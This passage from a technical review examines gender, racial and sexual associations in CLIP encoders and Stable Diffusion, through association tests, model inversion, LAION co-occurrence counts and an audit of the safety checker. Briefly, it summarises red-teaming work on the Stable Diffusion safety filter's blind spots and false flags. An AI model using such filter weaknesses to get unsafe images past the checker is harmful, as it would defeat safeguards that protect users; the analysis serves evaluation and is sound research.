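| Science | −0.07 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Medicine | 0.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 7 |
| Business | 0.32 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 8 |

The effect is large on average in business, nearly so in medicine, and weak in science. It varies a lot within a single model. ViT-L/14, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses, scored −0.07 for science and 1.11 for medicine. The OpenCLIP model showed a significant effect in all three fields, so the pattern isn't peculiar to OpenAI's training data. However, the nine results are not fully independent, because eight of the models learned from the same data and all nine were tested on the same pictures.

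As in the invented example, part of the effect may come from the job titles. If CLIP connects "chief executive" more strongly with men, d will be positive even if both sets of pictures are equally close to the sexual phrases. That would still reflect a gender stereotype, but not one about sexual content. Separate averages for the two sets of phrases would show whether this is happening, but the published table gives only d.

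The test also runs in the opposite direction from the LAION search, which starts from a harmless word and ranks pictures. The test starts from harmless pictures and measures their similarity to sexual phrases. Even with a model that has a d of 1.11, a search for "doctor" could return only ordinary photographs of doctors.

In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues used photographs from a psychological database of ten women, each posing fully clothed and partly clothed with the same expressions. The texts described a person either with or without mentioning an emotion. In all nine models, texts that mentioned anger fitted the clothed pictures relatively better. For strong expressions of anger, this effect was significant in seven models, with values of up to 1.37. The effect for sadness was significant in five models, but happiness showed no consistent pattern. A captioning system built on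 CLIP also used emotion words less than half as often for the partly clothed pictures as for the fully clothed ones.

Wolfe and colleagues interpret this as objectification, in which a viewer treats a person as a body and disregards her feelings. A more mundane explanation is that captions usually mention what is most unusual about a picture, so they may mention a woman's undress instead of her facial expression. Pictures of the same women in odd but unrevealing clothes would help distinguish the two explanations, as would pictures of men, but the researchers knew of no comparable database of men.

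Wolfe and colleagues also report that two CLIP-based image generators produced sexualised output far more often for teenage girls than for teenage boys.

### Hostile words and social groups

Ordinary words for religions, nationalities and other groups may also lie close to hostile language. To test such links, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compiled So-B-It, a list of 374 words, in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. The list groups the words by type of bias, such as appearance, criminal justice, religion and occupation. The abstract mentions ten types, but the published word table has nine.

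They put each word into a short caption and ranked the face photographs in FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 pictures balanced by gender and across seven racial groups. For a caption c and a group G, their score is

$$\text{C-ASC}(c,G) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{g\in G}\cos(c,g) - \operatorname{mean}_{h\notin G}\cos(c,h)}{\operatorname{std}_{u}\cos(c,u)}$$

where u runs over all the faces. The formula resembles d, but with one caption in place of two sets of attributes, so a second set of words cannot cause a high score.

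They also looked at the 100 faces closest to each caption and measured how evenly these were spread over m groups. If p_i is the share of group i, the normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\log p_i$$

It is 1 if the faces are spread evenly across the groups and 0 if they all belong to one group. For gender, a 90 to 10 split gives about 0.47.

An OpenCLIP model trained on two billion LAION pairs linked the word "terrorist" to Middle Eastern faces with a score of 1.05. For each of the four other groups in the same table, the highest score for any crime word was between 0.2 and 0.4. Across the four models tested, gender bias was greatest for occupations, and racial bias was greatest for religion, politics and education. The model that had been adjusted to reduce gender bias had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias.

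Hamidieh and colleagues argue that a face alone gives no evidence of crime or wealth, so any link must come from the model. This is mostly convincing, although photographs of faces also differ in expression, age and picture quality. Using a single caption also has a drawback, because a group whose pictures match all captions slightly better will seem linked to every word. This may have happened with the OpenCLIP model, which returned few Black or Latino faces for almost any word about behaviour. The link between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces is too strong and specific for this to fully explain it. The list also contains a few sexual words, but the paper reports no separate results for them.

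*Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023) covered groups that earlier studies had mostly left out. Its benchmark, MMBias, has 250 Flickr photographs and a set of short phrases for each of 14 groups defined by religion, nationality, disability or sexual orientation. The study used 60 pleasant and 60 unpleasant words as attributes and tested one CLIP model, ViT-B/32. A positive d means the first group is closer to the unpleasant words than the second group is.

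| Groups compared | Pictures with words | Text only | Pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim and Christian | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Jewish and Christian | 1.69 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| Arab and American | 1.28 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Mexican and American | 1.13 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| LGBTQ and heterosexual | 1.67 | 0.93 | 1.46 |
| Mental disability and no disability | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

These effects are very large, since the maximum is 2. Some of them may reflect what the pictures show. The photographs came from Flickr's search results, and the annotators removed irrelevant and explicit ones but were not told to remove unpleasant scenes. If pictures for one nationality more often showed war or protest, an accurate encoder would place them closer to unpleasant words. The benchmark's results for disability have a similar problem, because some of the unpleasant words describe a disability.

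The text-only column avoids this problem because it involves no photographs. It compares plain statements about a person's group with pleasant and unpleasant words, and it comes closest to showing that an ordinary word lies near hostile ones. The effects are large in all six comparisons. But the unpleasant words include words for poverty and sadness as well as violence, so a high d doesn't mean that a search for a nationality would return hate propaganda.

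### Do newer encoders show the same links?

No known study repeats the sexual tests on encoders from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a much broader study of pleasantness. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) ran 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP models, for a total of 3,406 results. The models were trained on 26 datasets, including several more recent and more heavily filtered than the original one. The tests compared women with men, young people with old, European Americans with African Americans, flowers with insects, and musical instruments with weapons.

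In 78.9% of the results, the effect had the same direction as in tests of people. Effect sizes for flowers and instruments averaged above 1 and differed little between models. Those for social groups were smaller and varied much more, and their direction sometimes depended on the type of input. For example, older people were rated more pleasant in pictures, but younger people were rated more pleasant in text. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) also reports that CLIP's picture and text embeddings show different biases. A link between two words is therefore weak evidence for a link between one of them and pictures of the other.

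Newer training data did not remove the effects. Ghate and colleagues found the strongest ones in models trained on data that a neural network had selected for quality, while neither model size nor dataset size made a significant difference. Models that performed better on standard tasks also separated weapons from instruments more strongly, with a correlation of 0.78. This separation is useful to a moderator, who wants an encoder that distinguishes a rifle from a violin, but it also means that better training is unlikely to weaken unsafe associations as a side effect.

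These results provide little information about sexual content. On average, women scored as more pleasant than men in every combination of pictures and text, as they do in studies of people. But a pleasantness test doesn't distinguish liking from sexualisation, so a model could pass one on women and still place their pictures close to sexual phrases.

Other recent work has similar limits. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) tests health professions on four CLIP and OpenCLIP models, none from a newer family. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) compares male and female faces with statements about kinds of work, such as domestic or technical labour. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that a single CLIP model can show different levels of bias on different groups of data from the same distribution. This is a particular concern for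 Wolfe and colleagues' test, which uses 20 pictures of women and 20 of men in each field.

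## What does generating images from the encoder itself reveal?

An association test can only find links between words and pictures chosen in advance. Inversion needs no pictures, because it starts from noise and optimises an image to match a text. Kazemi and colleagues presented an early inversion study at a 2024 workshop on safe generative AI. None of their prompts contained an explicit term, but a safety checker flagged many of the resulting images as sexual.

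### From a text to an image

If V is the image encoder, T the text encoder and p the prompt, the method looks for the image x that maximises

$$\cos\big(V(A(x)),\,T(p)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)-\beta\,\|x\|_1$$

The first term is the similarity between the prompt and a randomly altered copy A(x) of the image. The total variation TV(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so subtracting it discourages speckle. The last term discourages extreme pixel values. (The paper writes both penalties with plus signs, which works only if the weights α and β are negative.)

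At every step, the program takes a batch of copies of the image, rotates each by up to 30 degrees, shifts and rescales it, changes its colours, and adds noise to about half of the copies. It then adjusts the original's pixels so that the altered copies match the text better. A picture of a bird still looks like a bird when slightly tilted, but a pattern that the encoder only happens to match with the text tends to stop matching when altered. The image grows from 64 to 224 pixels wide over 3,400 steps.

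Without such help, inversion rarely gives a recognisable picture. An image of the final size has 150,528 colour values, while the embedding has only 512 numbers, so any image can be changed in at least 150,016 independent ways that, to a first approximation, leave its embedding the same. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, explain that the images matching an embedding include both recognisable pictures and patterns that look like noise. They also had to steer their method away from images that spelled out the prompt in letters.

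Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, adjusted a grey image to match the embedding of a photograph. An ordinary CLIP model produced only noise, but a version trained to resist small pixel changes produced a recognisable likeness. So an inverted image depends on the augmentations and penalties as well as on CLIP.

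The images in Kazemi and colleagues' study generally match their prompts, but some show the right things in the wrong relation. For example, inversion produced a big kitten chasing a small dog when the prompt described a big dog chasing a small kitten. An inverted image is therefore better evidence of which concepts a text's embedding contains than of how those concepts relate to each other.

### Which prompts led to flagged images?

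The checker flagged images for "A beautiful landscape" in three attempts that started from different noise. It also flagged images for a map of Africa and for a scientist at work. The paper doesn't report the total number of attempts for any of these prompts, so these examples show that such flags occur but not how often.

The experiment with celebrity names does give rates. Kazemi and colleagues inverted nine names 100 times each, using three models with the same architecture (ViT-B/16) but different training data. The averages here come from their counts for each name.

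| Training data | Women's names: average flags per 100 | Lowest and highest | Men's names: average flags per 100 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, unpublished | 66 | 9 and 94 | 14 | 7 and 22 |
| LAION-2B | 17 | 6 and 43 | 10.5 | 1 and 25 |
| LAION-400M | 37 | 20 and 53 | 11 | 3 and 19 |

There are only five women's names and four men's, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them.

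Another experiment inverted descriptions of unnamed people, again 100 times each, and a second CLIP model classified the resulting images as men or women. It classified 98 of the images for a successful university student as men, along with 97 for a person with a low-paying job and 96 for a person with a high-paying job, which suggests that the default is a man regardless of status. It classified all the images for nurses, midwives and kindergarten teachers as women.

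When the prompt specified a female student, all 100 images showed women, many with bras or partial nudity. Kazemi and colleagues do not report how many had bras or nudity, and they mention nothing similar for male students. Still, these images raise the possibility that the flags for celebrities have more to do with women in general than with particular names.

### How much does one flag prove?

Kazemi and colleagues used the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, which flags an image if its CLIP embedding is too similar to any of 17 sexual concepts. They report no systematic human rating of the flagged images. A flag could therefore mean that the image shows nudity, or only that a second CLIP model embeds it near words for nudity.

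The checker makes mistakes even on ordinary pictures. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) ran it on 11,685 photographs without people, and it wrongly flagged 131. A classifier that doesn't use CLIP flagged 10. On harmless photographs of people, these two classifiers and a third flagged women more often than men. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) found a similar imbalance when it applied the checker to images from Stable Diffusion. Women accounted for 35% of the original images but 52% of the unsafe labels, though some of the generated images may really have been explicit.

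Who is in a picture can also trigger the checker. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, generated harmless pictures of a public figure jumping into a pool in swimwear, and the checker blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced him with either of two other public figures, or with an unnamed man or woman. They also found abstract images that the checker places close to its unsafe concepts, which matters here because inverted images often look strange.

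The checker can also miss unsafe images. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), it flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as unsafe, partly because it mainly checks for sexual content. The counts for the nine names therefore don't measure violence or hate.

In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) show a problem with inversion itself. They ran Kazemi and colleagues' method on 10,000 captions of everyday photographs. The resulting images had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 with their captions, while real photographs generally stay below 0.4 with theirs. By two standard measures of realism, the images were also much less like photographs than those from D'Orazio and colleagues' own method, which reached only 0.39. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute the high similarity to overfitting, meaning the optimisation matched the target embedding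 at the expense of a natural picture.

An image that matches its own prompt too closely probably matches other texts too closely as well. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between captions. If an inverted image has a cosine of 0.61 with its prompt, and the rest of its embedding is at right angles to some unrelated text, its cosine with that text is about 0.61 × 0.51, or 0.31. This exceeds the 0.28 that LAION required for English image-caption pairs, so by this rough estimate an inverted image of a landscape could seem to match a sexual phrase as well as many real pictures match their captions.

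The checker uses a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14) than the one Kazemi and colleagues inverted, so the effect may only partly carry over. The effect is still a reason to distrust similarity thresholds when the images come from this kind of optimisation.

### Words near the prompt and near the image

Kazemi and colleagues suspected that the landscape prompt might lie close to sexual language. They searched 11,913 words for the 20 nearest to its embedding and found only harmless ones, such as "scenic", "mountains" and "peaceful". Offensive words appeared only when they searched for the words nearest to the inverted image.

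About one in six of the candidate words came from lists of body parts and offensive words, so a random selection of 20 would include about three. The list for the inverted image has far more, so the choice of candidates can't be the whole explanation. But most of its entries are insults or ethnic slurs that don't describe anything a picture could show, and nine of the 20 are compounds containing "head". The list looks more like a set of rare, similarly spelled words that happen to lie near an unnatural image than a description of nudity. Running the same search on an inverted image that the checker had passed would show whether such words also appear there.

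There is little evidence of association for the landscape. It may have triggered the checker through resemblance, since rounded hills in warm light share colours and curves with bare skin, but then real photographs of hills should trigger it too.

The evidence is better for the woman's name that had 94 flagged images with OpenAI's model. The words closest to her name include many sexual terms, and this result doesn't depend on the checker or on an optimised image. The paper's lists for two male actors and a female singer all contain swear words, but far fewer sexual terms. All four lists also contain fillers such as "oh", "eh" and "wow", so some of the words in each list are probably close to almost any name. Removing those shared words would give a cleaner comparison.

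The researchers then looked at the 200 words nearest to an ordinary photograph of the same woman. They found several sexual terms, many words for facial features and many first names. This adds little evidence, because 200 words picked at random would include about 32 from the lists of body parts and offensive words.

### Differences between names and training sets

Overfitting and a badly calibrated checker should raise the number of flags for all names. The men's average of 14 with OpenAI's model is a rough estimate of that effect, and four of the five women's names had at least 60 flags. With 100 inversions per name, differences in the starting noise would shift a count by about ten at most. The checker's bias against women may account for part of the gap, but it doesn't explain why the fifth woman's name had only 9 flags.

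Comparing the training sets is informative because the names, the checker and the architecture stayed the same. All five women's names were flagged least often with LAION-2B, while the men's average hardly changed between models. A checker that simply reacted to women would not produce this pattern.

Some of the drop from OpenAI's model to the others could come from the choice of names. If the researchers picked names for which OpenAI's model had already produced flagged images, we would expect lower counts on any other model. That selection can't so easily explain why the LAION-400M model produced 10 to 44 more flags than the other LAION model for each of the five women.

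With LAION-400M, every woman's name also had more flags than every man's. If gender made no difference, the chance of this happening with nine names split into five and four would be 1 in 126. With LAION-2B, the gap comes largely from one name. Without it, the women's average falls to about 11, the same as the men's.

Some models may also get fewer flags because they are harder to invert. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models made particularly bad image generators for no obvious reason, and a model that draws bodies poorly may get fewer flags. But a separate test by Kazemi and colleagues is evidence against this explanation. Models trained on 12 to 15 million pairs gave much worse images than one trained on 400 million. If more data leads to clearer images, the model trained on LAION-2B should have produced more recognisable nudity, but it had fewer flags.

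These differences are stronger evidence than any single flagged image, and they make it likely that some women's names are more strongly associated with sexual content in some models than in others. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that developers should curate training data more carefully. That may be good advice, but the experiment has only one model per dataset, so it can't separate the effect of explicit images from that of dataset size or training settings. The paper also cites an audit that found 12% more hateful content as LAION's datasets grew, so the larger dataset was not cleaner in every respect.

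### What would settle the rest?

No known study has repeated the flag counts. D'Orazio and colleagues tested how realistic the images were, but not whether they were explicit. They report that Safe-CLIP, a model modified to remove unsafe concepts, blocked harmful content in a preliminary test, but they give no figures. *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning* (2025) reuses two of the harmless prompts to show that its method needs fewer steps. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) uses inversion to study the shape of the embedding space.

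A proper control would start by having people rate the inverted images without knowing the prompt or the model. A second automatic checker would help only if it doesn't use CLIP. *UnsafeBench* (2024) describes three other common classifiers, but all of them take CLIP embeddings as input, so their agreement would not be independent evidence. The CLIP-free classifier that Leu and colleagues audited would be a better choice, although it was also trained on ordinary pictures and might misjudge inverted ones.

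The prompts should include the nine names, names of people who aren't famous, "a woman", "a man" and a random sample of harmless scenes. Some inversions should target random points in the space, to measure how often the checker flags meaningless images. Each optimisation should stop once its cosine similarity reaches that of a real photograph that fits the text. It would also help to invert a robust model like the one Croce and colleagues trained, since its embeddings stay close to the original model's and it is less prone to noise. If the landscape is no longer flagged under these conditions, its earlier flags were artefacts of the method.

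To test the effect of the explicit images in the training data, researchers would need to train several models with those images and several without, keeping everything else the same, including the number of pairs. If the models trained without them produced fewer images that the raters judged explicit for the same names, that would point to the training images as the cause.

Kazemi and colleagues warn that CLIP may not behave this way when people use it for tasks other than generating images. A search engine, for example, ranks existing photographs instead of optimising pixels. The experiment should therefore also have CLIP rank a fixed collection of real photographs for each name, with equal numbers of harmless and explicit pictures of other people. If CLIP ranked the explicit photographs higher for names with many flagged inversions than for comparable names, the association would also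 affect search.

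## Where do the associations come from?

Models with the same architecture but different training data produced different numbers of flagged images, which suggests that the associations come from the data. The contrastive loss explains how this can happen. Take one caption in a batch, with embedding y_i, and its own image, with embedding x_i. The half of the loss that concerns picking the right image moves y_i in the direction

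$$x_i - \sum_{j} q_j\,x_j$$

where q_j is the probability that the model currently gives to image j for this caption. The caption moves towards its own image and away from other images that the model wrongly favours. All captions go through the same encoder, so a step for one caption also moves others that contain the same words. Suppose a word often occurs in captions of nude photographs. The people and rooms in them differ, so their effects largely cancel out over many batches, but the nudity pulls the same way every time. The word ends up nearer to nudity even if no caption mentions it.

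How near it ends up depends on relative frequency, not on the raw number of pairs. An encoder flexible enough to minimise the loss exactly would give a text t and an image v the similarity

$$\cos(t,v) = \tau\,\log\frac{P(t,v)}{P(t)\,P(v)} + \text{constant}$$

The fraction compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Real encoders can only approximate it. Suppose, for example, that 30% of the captions containing a certain word belong to explicit pictures and 70% to ordinary portraits, while explicit pictures make up 1% of the whole dataset and portraits 10%. Explicit pictures are then 30 times as common with this word as they are overall, and portraits 7 times. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the cosine for explicit pictures is higher by 0.01 × ln(30/7), or about 0.015. A search for the word would therefore return explicit pictures first, even though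 most captions containing it describe portraits.

Removing a random half of all explicit pictures makes them rarer by the same factor among the word's captions and in the whole dataset, so the advantage stays at 0.015. A real encoder would probably learn the link less well from fewer examples, but removing only some explicit material may still achieve much less than removing nearly all of it.

### How a link carries over into new sentences

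The link matters more because CLIP's associations also affect sentences unlike those in the training captions, as Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *When are Lemons Purple?*. They put photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side, making 494 pairs, and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options. With a single object, CLIP was right 92.9% of the time. With two, it was right 1.1% of the time, far below the 20% expected from guessing, and 93.2% of the time it chose the other object's colour, such as purple for a lemon next to an aubergine.

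Their explanation is that CLIP treats a text as a bag of concepts, without tracking which attribute belongs to which object. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour, but no word in the text names the aubergine. Aubergines are so often purple that the word "purple" partly stands in for the missing name. The researchers call this concept association bias. When they repeated the test with unnaturally coloured objects, such as a red lemon, CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time. The strong preference for the wrong colour disappeared, so it must have depended on the learned link between object and colour.

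In this experiment, "purple" stands in for a word that is missing from the text. An ordinary word could stand in for an explicit one in the same way, and in a bag of concepts it would do so anywhere in a sentence. Even negating the word may not break the link. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* that CLIP might match a caption about a photo without apples to a picture of apples. But each word in a bag contributes only part of the result, so the link should weaken as a sentence gets longer and more specific. Yamada and colleagues tested colours and parts of objects, not unsafe content, so it is still unclear how much of an unsafe link remains in a long sentence.

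Contrastive training seems to encourage the bias. On a scale from 0 (always the right colour) to 1 (always the other object's colour), CLIP scored 0.96, while OFA, a model trained only to produce text piece by piece, scored 0.11. The two models differ in other ways too, but the result makes sense because a batch rarely contains two captions with the same words arranged differently, so an encoder loses little by ignoring the arrangement. A larger image encoder did not help, as nine CLIP versions all scored between 0.86 and 0.96.

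### Counting people in LAION-400M

Testing the co-occurrence explanation requires knowing what the training data pairs with each word. Hamidieh and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns in the captions of a subset of LAION-400M, but captions often contain little information about the people pictured. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the images themselves. Their copy had 90.7% of the original pairs, because LAION distributes only web addresses for the images and some images were no longer available.

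An object detector drew 276,824,258 boxes around people. One annotator checked 200 images and found the boxes entirely correct in 82.5% of them. In 10%, the detector had drawn a box around something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. The researchers then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable at that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images.

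For gender, three multimodal language models sorted a sample of three million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The researchers trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used it to label the rest. It matched 97.2% of the labels held back from training, but the same three models had produced those labels. Its scores of 95% and 90% on two datasets labelled by people are more informative.

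They labelled perceived race or ethnicity in a similar way, with seven groups and an "unclear" option. Two people also labelled 648 of the images. Their agreement with the classifier, corrected for chance, was 0.638 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.654. The classifier is therefore about as reliable as a person, but people are only moderately reliable on this question. All the labels describe how people look to others, not how they identify themselves.

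Men accounted for about 42% of the boxes and women for 35%. Girrbach and colleagues then selected the captions containing any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share with crime-related words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
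| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative in tone, compared with 21% of those for women. Among ethnic groups, this share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

The crime list includes "arrest", "suspect" and "prosecution", so some of the pictures may show police officers, lawyers or victims. This makes the table a poor guide to who is portrayed as a criminal, but it hardly matters for what an encoder learns, since the loss depends only on which words and pictures occur together. The ethnicity classifier was trained on boxes from images whose captions mentioned related countries or terms. If many of those were news photographs, the classifier may partly recognise the setting instead of the person, which would inflate the figure for Middle Eastern people. The table is consistent with the strong link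 between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces that Hamidieh and colleagues found, although their model learned from a larger LAION dataset.

### What the linear fit establishes

Girrbach and colleagues also tested how well such counts predict a model's gender bias. They used 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, each of which occurs in at least 100 captions, and separately 356 words from So-B-It. For each word, they took the images that show only women or only men and calculated the women's share. For the model's bias, they used the same kind of score as Hamidieh and colleagues, here comparing the word's similarity to pictures of women with its similarity to pictures of men. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's bias b_c for each word c from the women's share, and measured its success by

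$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_c (b_c-\hat b_c)^2}{\sum_c (b_c-\bar b)^2}$$

where b̂_c is the prediction and b̄ is the average bias. R² is the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for.

The researchers summarise their results as showing that 60 to 70% of gender bias can be predicted from direct co-occurrence. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 when the test pictures came from the same dataset, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other picture collections. Eleven more CLIP models showed similar patterns, though the fit was worse for the words in So-B-It. The researchers also generated 742,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and measured the share that showed women for each word, which gave R² values of 0.64 and 0.63.

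That percentage describes differences between words, not the total amount of bias. If a model moved every word towards men by the same amount, or made every link twice as strong, R² would not change, so it can't show whether a model exaggerates the bias in its data. The remaining 30 to 40% doesn't measure exaggeration either, since some of it must come from labelling errors and the choice of test pictures.

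The counts could plausibly cause the associations, because the loss provides a mechanism and the data existed before the model. But they may also reflect broader patterns in web data. Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, and version 1.4 uses a text encoder that OpenAI trained on unpublished data. Yet the LAION-400M counts predict Stable Diffusion's bias about as well as they predict CLIP's. At least part of this predictive power must come from patterns that many web collections share, so we can't infer from the fit what would happen if someone changed the counts in one dataset. Testing this would require changing the counts for some words and retraining from scratch. Even then, some associations might remain, because a word can acquire them indirectly, through other words that often occur beside it.

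A word's lean towards women or men also doesn't measure how readily it leads to explicit content. "Nurse" could lean heavily towards women even if every picture of a nurse in the dataset were harmless. The same method would work with the share of explicit pictures instead of the share of women, but so far the closest evidence is the string counts for three words in LAION-400M and the different flag rates for celebrity names across training sets. The method might need more data for rarer subjects. Girrbach and colleagues' results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who were not white.

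### Does data selection matter more than scale?

If co-occurrence causes the bias, models trained on different data should differ more than models of different sizes. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues tested 43 CLIP models on 1,004 computer-generated faces, which people had rated for 34 attributes. For each attribute, they ranked the faces by their similarity to a description such as "trustworthy" minus their similarity to its opposite, and correlated the ranking with the human ratings. Their most useful comparison covers 27 models, one for each combination of three architectures, three LAION datasets and three lengths of training.

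| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The correlation with people's judgments, averaged over all 34 attributes, was about 0.31 for models trained on the smallest dataset and 0.42 for those trained on the largest. The number of parameters and the length of training had no significant effect. The best predictor of the correlation for an attribute was how much people agreed with each other about it. This fits the co-occurrence explanation, since models can only learn a stereotype from captions if many caption writers share it. But it is also partly a result of the method, because no model can correlate well with ratings that are mostly noise.

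According to the abstract, impressions of trustworthiness and sexuality emerge only with the largest dataset. The table supports this for trustworthiness, but the correlation for sexuality was already 0.30 with the smallest dataset. "Sexuality" here means perceived sexual orientation and is unrelated to explicit content.

Ghate and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of the training data from those of dataset size, architecture and parameter count, none of which were significant. Models trained on data selected by a neural network had effect sizes 0.61 higher than models trained on CC12M, a dataset of 12 million image-text pairs whose creators replaced people's names with a generic word. For seven other families of datasets, effect sizes were 0.31 to 0.40 higher than for CC12M. These differences don't measure only prejudice, because eight of the 26 tests compare flowers with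 insects or instruments with weapons, and an encoder that is better at telling such things apart gets a higher score. Ghate and colleagues suspect that the missing names explain the low scores for CC12M, but they did not test this.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compare OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP in *Data Matters Most* and likewise conclude that the source of the data is the key factor. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) extends the comparison to 194 public models trained on 24 datasets.

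In these studies, the data matters more than the size of the model, but the findings on dataset size differ. Wolfe and colleagues found more human-like bias with more data, Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect, and an earlier study of nine models, which they cite, found less bias. The effect is hard to isolate partly because larger datasets usually differ in other ways too. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) kept the architecture fixed and compared models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, but LAION had required a higher similarity between image and caption for the smaller dataset. Wolfe and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because their 80 million pairs are a subset of the 2.3 billion, and it suggests that scale has a real but modest effect. How the data is selected looks more important, though most of the selection in these studies was meant to improve accuracy,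 not to remove unsafe links.

### Would filtering remove indirect access?

None of these studies retrained the encoder without explicit images. The closest experiment is *CLIP The Bias*, which tested whether balancing the training data reduces social bias. Balancing tended to improve classification but sometimes made retrieval worse. Fine-tuning was effective against the over- or under-representation of groups but less effective against associations, which gives some reason to doubt that fine-tuning removes an association as well as clean data would have prevented it.

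The retraining experiment suggested above for celebrity names would also test filtering if researchers checked which images ordinary words retrieve. Before filtering, they should record how often each word occurs with explicit pictures. If these pairings cause the unsafe links, filtering should reduce unsafe results most for the words that occurred most often with explicit pictures, and hardly change results for words that never did. Researchers could also train another encoder with the explicit pictures kept but given new captions that describe them plainly. If ordinary words lost their unsafe links there too, the cause was the old captions rather than the presence of the pictures.

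The test should also include explicit queries, to check whether the filtered encoder still recognises explicit images. An encoder trained without nudity still assigns such images an embedding, perhaps near those of swimwear or sculpture, so a search for "beach" or "marble" might return them. In that case, removing every explicit image from the training data would have ended the learned association, but ordinary words could still retrieve explicit images that resemble swimwear or sculpture.

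## Do ordinary prompts make image generators produce unsafe pictures?

An image generator has a text encoder and a second network trained on its own image-text pairs. If an ordinary prompt leads to an unsafe picture, the encoder may have placed the prompt near unsafe content, the second network may have learned to associate the prompt's words with unsafe images, or both.

### How a prompt steers the picture

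Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. In training, a program adds random noise to an image, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and the embedding of its caption. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of about 50 steps. The text encoder only supplies the embedding, which for Stable Diffusion is a series of vectors, one per token. CLIP instead uses a single vector for each text when comparing texts with images, so findings about that vector may only partly apply to Stable Diffusion.

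The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, write this as

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

where z_t is the noisy image at step t, c_p is the embedding of prompt p, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The number s, called the guidance scale, is usually well above 1, and 7.5 is a common setting.

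Guidance can turn a moderate link into a strong one. It roughly weights each kind of picture by how common it is overall, multiplied by the s-th power of how much more common it is with the prompt. Suppose again that explicit pictures make up 30% of the training pictures for a certain word but only 1% of the whole dataset. At s = 1, the generator would draw explicit pictures 30% of the time. At s = 2, explicit pictures get a weight of 0.01 × 30² = 9 and all others get 0.99 × (0.7/0.99)², or about 0.5, so the explicit share rises to about 95%. Real generators don't follow this arithmetic closely. The arithmetic requires only that the encoder give the word an embedding the generator can distinguish from others, not that it place the word near nudity.

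An encoder can also cause the problem without such pairs. If it gives a harmless prompt almost the same embedding as an explicit one, the generator cannot distinguish them. An experiment could separate the two causes cleanly by training several generators on the same data with different encoders, and several on different data with the same encoder. None of the studies discussed here did this, though one comparison comes fairly close.

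### The I2P benchmark

Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. The collection, called I2P for "inappropriate image prompts", covers the same seven unsafe categories that Park and colleagues later used. The researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers, NudeNet or Q16, flagged it. NudeNet detects exposed genitals. Q16, which was trained on people's moral ratings of photographs, detects a much wider range of inappropriate content.

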